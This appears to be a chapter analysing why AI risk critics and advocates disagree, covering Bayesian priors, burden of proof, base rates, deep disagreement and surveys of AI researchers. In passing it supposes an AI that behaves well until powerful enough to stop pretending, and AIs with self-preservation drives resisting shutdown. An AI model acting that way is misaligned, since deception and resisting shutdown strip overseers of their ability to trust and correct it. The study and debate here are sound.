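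### Extraordinary claims and Bayes' rule

The philosopher Dan Williams gives one of the more careful versions of the critics' rule in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" that consists of three predictions. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI. The resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task. Those systems will then transform the world almost at once, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams's first reason for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest change in human history starts with a low prior probability, and only very strong evidence should raise it much.

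Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible skeptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny what they can plainly do, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Williams also grants that the evidence for rapid progress is good, and his examples include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude in November 2026.

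He concedes that no skeptical argument he knows of is decisive, so skeptics must allow that the advocates might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also concedes that the strongest skeptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of change, not on the direction in which AI is heading. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly than advocates expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually.

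The second concession limits how far the rule applies. A transformation within a few years is an extraordinary claim, but after the results of 2025 and 2026, the claim that AI will become much more capable and matter a great deal is hardly extraordinary. A critic who uses the rule against the short timeline has not addressed this broader prediction, which sets no date.

The critics' rule follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The formula is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

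*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)*

By the end of a 2023 study, the median skeptical forecaster put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned forecaster put it at 20 per cent. Suppose a critic and an advocate start from those figures, and both then learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't.

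| | Critic | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.12% | 20% |
| Odds before | 0.0012 | 0.25 |
| Odds afterwards | 0.012 | 2.5 |
| Probability afterwards | 1.2% | 71% |

The advocate now thinks catastrophe more likely than not, while the critic still thinks it very unlikely. The advocate's odds are still about 208 times the critic's, as they were at the start, because both multiplied their odds by the same number. No amount of evidence that they interpret the same way will change that ratio.

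The ratio matters less when the evidence is overwhelming. If both saw evidence a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the critic would reach 99.9 per cent and the advocate would be even more confident, so they would practically agree. Reassuring evidence also brings the percentages closer. If the evidence were ten times more likely if the claim is false, the advocate would fall to about 2.4 per cent and the critic to about 0.012 per cent. But to reach even odds, the critic needs evidence about 830 times more likely if the claim is true. For a claim about extinction, evidence that strong might arrive too late to be useful.

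The example assumes that both people agree on how strongly the evidence points, and often they don't. Suppose AI systems behave well for ten years. A critic may find this very reassuring. An advocate may think that a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. That advocate would expect the same ten years whether or not the systems were dangerous, so their estimate should barely change. The two then move further apart in odds as well as in percentages.

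The critics' rule is also easy to misuse. A low prior is a starting point, and each new estimate should begin from the last one. Someone who doubted in 2015 that machines would soon prove famous theorems, and has since watched them do it, can't go back to the 2015 prior whenever a new claim comes up.

### How high stakes lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price starts from the cost of being wrong. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, written in response to the *Nature* editorial on AI doomsday, argues roughly as follows:

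1. Anyone who manages a hazard should watch for ways it could go badly wrong, including unlikely ones.
2. The worse the outcome, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
3. Human extinction is about as bad as outcomes get, so people can safely ignore it only if its probability is extremely low.
4. Several of the leading scientists in AI think the probability is not that low.
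5. Anyone who wants to set the worry aside therefore needs a far stronger case than someone who wants others to take it seriously.

For the second premise, Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that everyone, including scientists, is responsible for considering what happens if they are wrong. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones, which is why the prosecution carries the heavier burden of proof. Price thinks that people who dismiss the risk of extinction should carry it for the same kind of reason.

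His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether they were supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. NASA had treated launching as the default and made the engineers argue for stopping, even though launching wrongly would kill seven people and waiting unnecessarily would only delay the flight.

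Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how safe AI should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has about one accident per 10 million flights, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Even the skeptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12 per cent is about 12,000 times that limit. The comparison is loose, because one figure is the risk of a single flight and the other covers the rest of the century, but even a large correction would still leave a gap.

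The best-known objection is Pascal's mugging, a close relative of the wager that Richards and colleagues brought up. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward later. If the promised reward is big enough, handing over the wallet seems like a good bet even if the chance of getting the reward is minuscule. Similarly, if decision-makers had to take tiny probabilities seriously, anyone could block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, but replies that decision-makers can consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities people actually claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

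The second reply works against anyone who accepts a figure like 0.12 per cent, but not against a critic who rejects the claimed probabilities and says one in a billion. The case against that critic depends on the first reply, and Price acknowledges that major figures in AI are on both sides. He thinks the doubters among them should still estimate how likely they are to be wrong.

How much the stakes matter depends on what people must give up to take a precaution. A precaution that is certain to work is worth taking when the probability of the loss multiplied by its size exceeds the value of what they give up. One that removes only part of the risk needs a higher probability of loss to justify it.

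| Size of the loss | How well the precaution works | Worth taking above | Critic at 0.12% | Advocate at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times the cost | Removes all the risk | 0.01% | Takes it | Takes it |
| 10,000 times the cost | Removes a hundredth of the risk | 1% | Declines | Takes it |
| 10 times the cost | Removes all the risk | 10% | Declines | Takes it |

In the first row, the critic and the advocate should act alike, even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Testing a model before its release might be a precaution of this kind. A long ban on advanced AI might be closer to the last row for someone who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty, because the ban would delay those benefits. People who start by arguing about the probability of extinction may therefore disagree mainly about how much harm a particular policy would do or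 whether it would work.

Philosophers who dismiss AI risk may be confident that it is negligible, or they may think people should ignore it even though it isn't. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a fellow philosopher calls both positions unreasonable. The table shows a third position, accepting that the risk is real but rejecting a particular precaution.

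Advocates also borrow a burden of proof from engineering. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes regulating advanced AI like other high-risk industries, where developers must show that they keep risks below an acceptable level. Yampolskiy made a similar demand of skeptics in *AI Risk Skepticism*, writing that safety researchers do not have to show that AI may be dangerous, because developers must show that it is safe, both when they release it and for as long as it runs.

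This is a sensible rule for someone who sells a product, but it doesn't answer a critic who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because the lack of a safety case for a machine is no evidence that anybody can build it. The rule also needs a standard developers can meet. Yampolskiy has argued elsewhere that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion. If he is right, requiring developers to prove that a superintelligence will stay safe amounts to banning it, and he would do better to argue for the ban openly. *Affirmative safety* avoids this problem by asking for an acceptable level of risk, though people then have to agree on the level.

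### Which history to count

Critics and advocates often take their priors from different base rates. According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the skeptical forecasters behind the 0.12 per cent figure thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group behind the 20 per cent figure gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct.

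Who has the burden of proof depends on the choice of precedent. If AI is one more technology, like electricity or the internet, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what makes it different. The burden shifts to those who predict survival if AI is more like a new and cleverer species, since they then have to explain why people will fare better than the species that humans displaced.

Both precedents have weaknesses. No past technology has wiped out humanity, but nobody would be here to count one that had, so the clean record is less reassuring than it looks. The risk it implies also depends on which technologies people count. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has never happened in *n* tries has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening on the next. Someone who counts ten world-changing technologies gets 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Someone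 who counts a thousand important inventions gets about 0.1 per cent. Neither is a serious estimate of the danger from AI, but the same record has produced one figure close to the advocates' and another close to the critics'.

The species precedent relies heavily on a single case, our own. Humans also evolved to compete for food and territory, whereas engineers design AI. Critics emphasize this difference, as *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found by using several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. One optimistic argument was that a designed system lacks the drives that would make it harm people. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. The paper summarizes this as a dispute over whether AI is an artifact that its makers can anticipate and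 control or a process that exceeds their foresight. Researchers can study part of that question by checking whether trained systems acquire goals that nobody intended.

Their comparison of Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is overstated, shows them drawing different conclusions from the same history. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy, on a different episode, argued that people recover from cybersecurity failures and try again, but extinction allows no second attempt. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether a record of recoverable failures is evidence about an unrecoverable one.

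According to Lohn, the concerned forecasters were also readier to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, calls the skeptical attitude a "conservative epistemology", in which people don't accept strong conclusions from abstract argument without more direct data. The commenter thinks this attitude may be the main thing dividing AI researchers on the subject.

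Critics have reason to doubt an argument that depends on many steps. If it needs six, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 26 per cent chance of being right. It probably fails, even though every step may look convincing. But if three independent arguments of that quality led to the same conclusion, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 60 per cent. Real arguments usually share assumptions, so the true figure would be lower.

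Optimists also reason in several steps. LeCun's reassurance requires that good AI systems be at least as capable as hostile ones, that people use them, and that new discoveries spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Koçak and colleagues counted an average of 5.85 premises behind each pessimistic conclusion and 5.47 behind each optimistic one across all the AI topics on the podcast. A critic who distrusts long arguments would therefore have to distrust both almost equally. A better version of the objection is that no observations support the most important step in a forecast of extinction, whereas a forecast of gradual change extends what people have already observed.

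### What a probability of doom can mean

Other critics say figures like 0.12 and 20 per cent are meaningless. Casinos and insurers calculate probabilities from many repeated events, but nobody has a record of worlds that built superintelligence. Lohn accepts part of this criticism. He separates randomness, such as which face of a die lands on top, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance, and that a single probability hides this.

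His example is a die with three visible sides and three hidden ones. One visible side has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star?

- The evidence guarantees one star among six sides. This gives 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence in favor.
- Two sides certainly have no star, so as many as four could have one. This gives 4/6, or Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against.
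- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

An expert asked for the chance of catastrophe could have any of the three in mind. Lohn therefore wants experts to divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two.

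The two camps might then agree more than they seem to. Lohn uses the median forecasts from the start of the study, 0.1 per cent for the skeptics and 25 per cent for the concerned group. Both forecasts can be reproduced if the skeptics assign 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 to no catastrophe and 0.5 to ignorance, while the concerned group assigns 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The two groups then have the same Belief in catastrophe. They differ only in how much evidence they think there is against it, and therefore in how much they think is unknown.

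These numbers would also explain why one side's estimates might move more than the other's. If both groups add another 0.001 to their certainty that there will be no catastrophe, and reduce their ignorance by the same amount, the concerned group's probability falls from 25 per cent to about 17, because it had rested on almost no certainty either way. The skeptics' probability hardly changes.

Lohn does not claim that the forecasters thought this way. From their arguments, he expects that the concerned group was highly certain of catastrophe and the skeptics were highly certain against it, which would make much of the disagreement real. Nobody asked the forecasters the extra questions that would settle this.

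His method has problems too, and he admits several. Suppose one expert gives a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and another gives 20. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, combining their views as independent evidence produces a Belief of 32 per cent. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule produces about 4 per cent, and a rival rule produces 3 per cent with a Plausibility of 32. Forecasters also have far more practice with probabilities than with Belief. And a wide range between Belief and Plausibility can leave a policymaker without a clear answer. The shared Belief of 0.05 per cent is enough to justify a precaution worth taking above 0.01 per cent. But if a precaution is worth taking only above 10 per cent, Plausibility meets the threshold and Belief doesn't, so the policymaker still has to choose which one to use.

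Price defends rough probabilities by arguing that people often have to act without better ones. There were no large statistical trials of the space shuttle either. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers' guess was quite good. But they were guessing about a machine they had built and tested, and nobody has built or tested a superintelligence. The example shows that an informed guess can be much better than an official target, but not whether anyone's guess about AI is informed enough.

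### Is it a deep disagreement?

So far the two sides have seemed to reason in similar ways from different starting points. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005) describes a worse situation, deep disagreement, and contrasts it with ordinary disputes. If two people disagree about which of two baseball players hit more triples last year, they can look it up, because both trust the record book. Fogelin claims that argument works only against such a background of many shared beliefs and a shared procedure for settling differences.

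In a deep disagreement that background is missing. The two sides clash over "framework propositions", basic commitments that belong to a whole system of beliefs and ways of thinking. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and they will still disagree after settling the facts and answering every ordinary criticism. Fogelin's example is abortion, where people can agree about when a fetal heartbeat begins and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such disputes. For Fogelin, anger or stubbornness alone does not make a dispute deep, since a stubborn person is ignoring reasons he would accept on another subject.

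The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* treats much of the existential risk debate as a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty. Unprecedented events have no track record to consult, and each side appeals to a standard of evidence that the other has already rejected for this subject. An advocate offers a theoretical argument, and the critic asks for data. The critic then cites the history of technology, and the advocate answers that it doesn't apply to something more intelligent than people.

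Facts do change minds in this debate, which Fogelin's account of deep disagreement would not predict. Hofstadter changed his mind after seeing what AI systems could do. Williams remains a skeptic but treats measurements of AI progress as evidence against his position. Critics and advocates also share many methods. Both use probabilities and make forecasts that can fail, and some bet against each other.

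The podcast study is also evidence against a deep disagreement, at least one about values. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. About 40 per cent of these concerned what causes what and 26 per cent were forecasts, both well above the shares of such premises in the arguments. Only 11 per cent concerned values, which was below the share of value premises in the arguments. Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disputes over causes and forecasts, but think disputes over values need negotiation.

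The study used guests from one podcast, who may not be typical, and relied on language models for the sorting. A bigger limitation is that it has five categories of premise (definitions, current facts, forecasts, causes and values) but none for standards of reasoning. If LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about how far to trust a theoretical argument, the method would probably classify this as a disagreement about causes or forecasts. The result is therefore good evidence that the two sides want similar things, but weaker evidence that they agree on how to find out what will happen.

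Some philosophers reject Fogelin's pessimism. Feldman argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that a rational resolution is always available. If two people consult equally trustworthy encyclopedias that name different winners of the 1955 World Series, both should suspend judgment until they learn more. Doing so ends their disagreement, even though they still don't know who won. People who think in degrees of belief can resolve a disagreement by adopting the same degree. Feldman sees no reason to treat framework propositions differently, since a person's total evidence must support such a proposition, count against it or be neutral.

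Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, replies that this kind of resolution is superficial. On one reading, Fogelin's worry was that people lack the common ground that makes argument possible, and two people can reach the same verdict without gaining any. If the critic at 0.12 per cent and the advocate at 20 per cent try to compromise on a forecast, averaging the percentages gives about 10 per cent, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7 per cent. They would need to agree on a method before they could agree on a number. Even then, they could disagree again if they interpreted the next piece of evidence differently.

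Fogelin wrote that argument becomes impossible only to the extent that the shared background is missing. Advocates and critics share much of that background when they argue about what a particular model can do, because they can test the model. They share much less when they argue about how far theory should change anyone's estimate of the likelihood of an event that has never happened, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent.

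## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

One way to choose between estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent is to ask the people who build AI. Researchers have surveyed them since at least 1972, but the answers have settled less than either side hoped, partly because people interpret them differently.

### One poll, two conclusions

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, which reported a poll of fellows of the AAAI, the main professional society for AI. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of 193 fellows, 80 replied.

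| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 per cent of the fellows superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His headline presented this result about timing as a finding about danger.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom, too, thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic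 risks of climate change.

They were right about this. Etzioni's figures are evidence that superintelligence is not near, but he used them to dispute the claim that it is dangerous. Later in the article he made the narrower and more defensible statement that the data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon, though Bostrom's book had made no such prediction.

Dafoe and Russell's evidence was thinner than they made it sound. They cited a poll of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom, who ran the poll in 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), got only 29 replies from that group, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15 per cent also covers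 both disappointing outcomes and existential catastrophe. The group's average estimate was 8 per cent for catastrophe alone and 60 per cent for good or extremely good outcomes. People who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, put catastrophe at 24 per cent.

The two polls agree quite well on timing. The median researcher in the most-cited group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050, and expected superintelligence some time later. Anyone who held that view in 2016 would have chosen "more than 25 years" in that year's poll.

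Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell". He did not address the objection that his question never mentioned danger. Forty-four of the fellows had identified themselves to him, including Geoffrey Hinton, who seven years later was among the best-known people warning about AI. Etzioni's article doesn't include Hinton's answer.

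### A median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16

Müller and Bostrom mention a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial".

The largest of the later surveys with detailed results dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 took part. A randomly chosen group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

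The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it stays the same however high the top answers go. The mean is the total of the answers divided by the number of people, so a minority with high answers can raise it a lot. Here half the group answered 5 per cent or less, which contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their average answer was at least 27 per cent. Because the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, about a quarter of the group must have answered 19 per cent or more.

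Many AI researchers think the risk is close to zero, while a large minority put it at about one in six or higher. A critic can therefore quote 5 per cent as the view of AI researchers and an advocate can quote 16 per cent, and both will be reporting the survey correctly, though neither number describes this range of opinion.

The answers also do not divide neatly into an optimistic camp and a pessimistic one. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

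Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion. They described the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent thought it about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level was 10 per cent, rising to 60 per cent within thirty years. These answers about the speed of progress had hardly changed since 2016, although the forecast date for human-level AI had moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year before the survey.

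### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

A one-off survey can't show whether a particular person has changed their mind, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has questioned the same panel repeatedly since summer 2025. The experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) come from a wider range of jobs than the authors Grace surveyed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counted 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

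Most of the experts and superforecasters on the panel changed their forecasts little during a period of rapid progress in AI. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among all the panelists who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 per cent moved up by more than one level, and 11 per cent moved down by more than one.

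The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It gives these forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

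| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about danger is therefore a disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two scenarios, and that two experts accept every figure in the bottom row. If one gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and the other gives it 80 per cent, the first should put the risk of catastrophe this century at 2.8 per cent and the second at 8.4 per cent. They could argue about AI safety for a long time without noticing that they agree on the risk in each scenario and disagree only on how likely rapid progress is.

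In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. That is a better crux than most in this debate because people can observe how governments respond to accidents.

Some of LEAP's results are predictions about how its panel will later judge AI progress. The institute had to revise its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after commenters noticed that it had presented these predictions as probabilities of the progress itself. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. The panel's AGI forecast is similarly about future agreement. The median expert sees an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists,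 and if that happens expects it in about 2050.

Even experts disagree widely about predictions that can be clearly checked. In 2025 about a quarter of an expert panel gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

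Survey results depend heavily on who is sampled. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, whereas 38 per cent of the researchers in Grace's survey gave 10 per cent or more. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave even higher estimates, with a median of about 50 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

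Opinion may also be shifting towards caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress and 38 per cent preferred faster. But Grace and colleagues asked respondents which speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an answer, so the difference between the surveys may overstate the change.

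### What researchers object to

Survey percentages don't show why one researcher thinks existential risk from AI is negligible and another thinks it is one in three. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, transcribed 42 of these interviews and used the language model Claude to extract the main objections. Field then rewrote the nine most common objections as statements, reversing some to favour the advocates, and asked a new group of AI experts whether they agreed.

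| Statement (shortened) | Agree |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |
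| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

The objections in the first two rows are about whether AGI is near, and those in the next three are about whether it would be dangerous. An advocate who explains why an AI might resist being turned off hasn't addressed the objection of a researcher who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI.

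Gates also noticed that machine-learning researchers preferred reading technical material, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to reading philosophical material. If that is typical, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was unlikely to persuade them, however good its arguments were. The interviews are less informative about what researchers already knew, because Gates supplied the arguments. Field's survey tried to measure that existing knowledge.

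### Do skeptics know the literature?

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, which also funded the work. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Field's reported averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from seven people.

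Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that anyone could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives also tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the first set of views generally wanted AGI sooner.

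This shows which opinions go together, but it doesn't sort the respondents into two camps. Since 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that those risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is sensible to think a danger is exaggerated and still want professionals to look into it.

The best-known result comes from asking respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety. About 63 per cent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58 per cent for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, and 33 per cent for the "alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI to pursue human values and interests.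 Field's abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The respondents least familiar with AI safety terms were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which corresponds to only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion, although Field describes the overall link as strong. Some of this correlation may come from the safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs and whose opinions were far from everyone else's. Recalculating it without them would show how much is left.

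Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. Yampolskiy made this charge earlier in *AI Risk Skepticism*, writing that there is "no excuse" for not reading the main books. He compared AI researchers who give opinions on safety to a cement expert who gives opinions on where a building's emergency exits should go.

Field's survey included a small test of this. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an essay on alignment by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing, which fits what Gates had noticed, but concern rose only slightly, an increase chance could explain. If doubters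 had never met the argument, a clear statement of it by a leading computer scientist should have made some of them more concerned. But the test was weak, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text.

The cause could also run the other way, with worried people seeking out the literature. Grace and colleagues found something similar in their much larger survey, where people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9 per cent and people who had thought little about them gave 5. They warned that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. (They also report that 71 per cent of the first group, against 34 per cent of the second, gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. Elsewhere in the paper both groups have a median of 5 per cent for those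 outcomes, and the two results can't both be right.)

A third possibility is that the questions measured familiarity with one community's jargon. Half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is the core idea of instrumental convergence, but nearly two-thirds barely knew that term. At least 14 per cent must therefore have accepted the idea while barely knowing its name. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with a term from their own field, as 43 per cent knew little or nothing of "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in machine learning theory.

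Critics can turn Field's argument around. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a critic could say that people are alarmed because they don't understand how AI works. Similarly, 55 per cent of the researchers in Grace's survey said that people's concerns about future AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Each side can thus cite a survey as evidence that the other is uninformed. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AI will end up destroying humans, and another named the belief that people can turn off a badly behaved AI.

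Field's data support the jargon explanation more directly than the other two, but they don't rule out that researchers become concerned before they read the safety literature. Testing whether ignorance causes doubt would require a longer experiment, in which randomly chosen researchers spend weeks reading the safety literature while others study something else, and both groups give their estimates again months later.

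### Who answers, and what they are answering

Only 15 per cent of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so skeptics often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey, answers much of this well. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. And people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, gave the same median estimate of 5 per cent as everyone else.

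That makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. But 85 per cent of the people invited never replied. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or more, they make up about one in thirteen of those invited, and the rest of the field might be more or less worried. The answers could also be biased towards early dates, because people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can do, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

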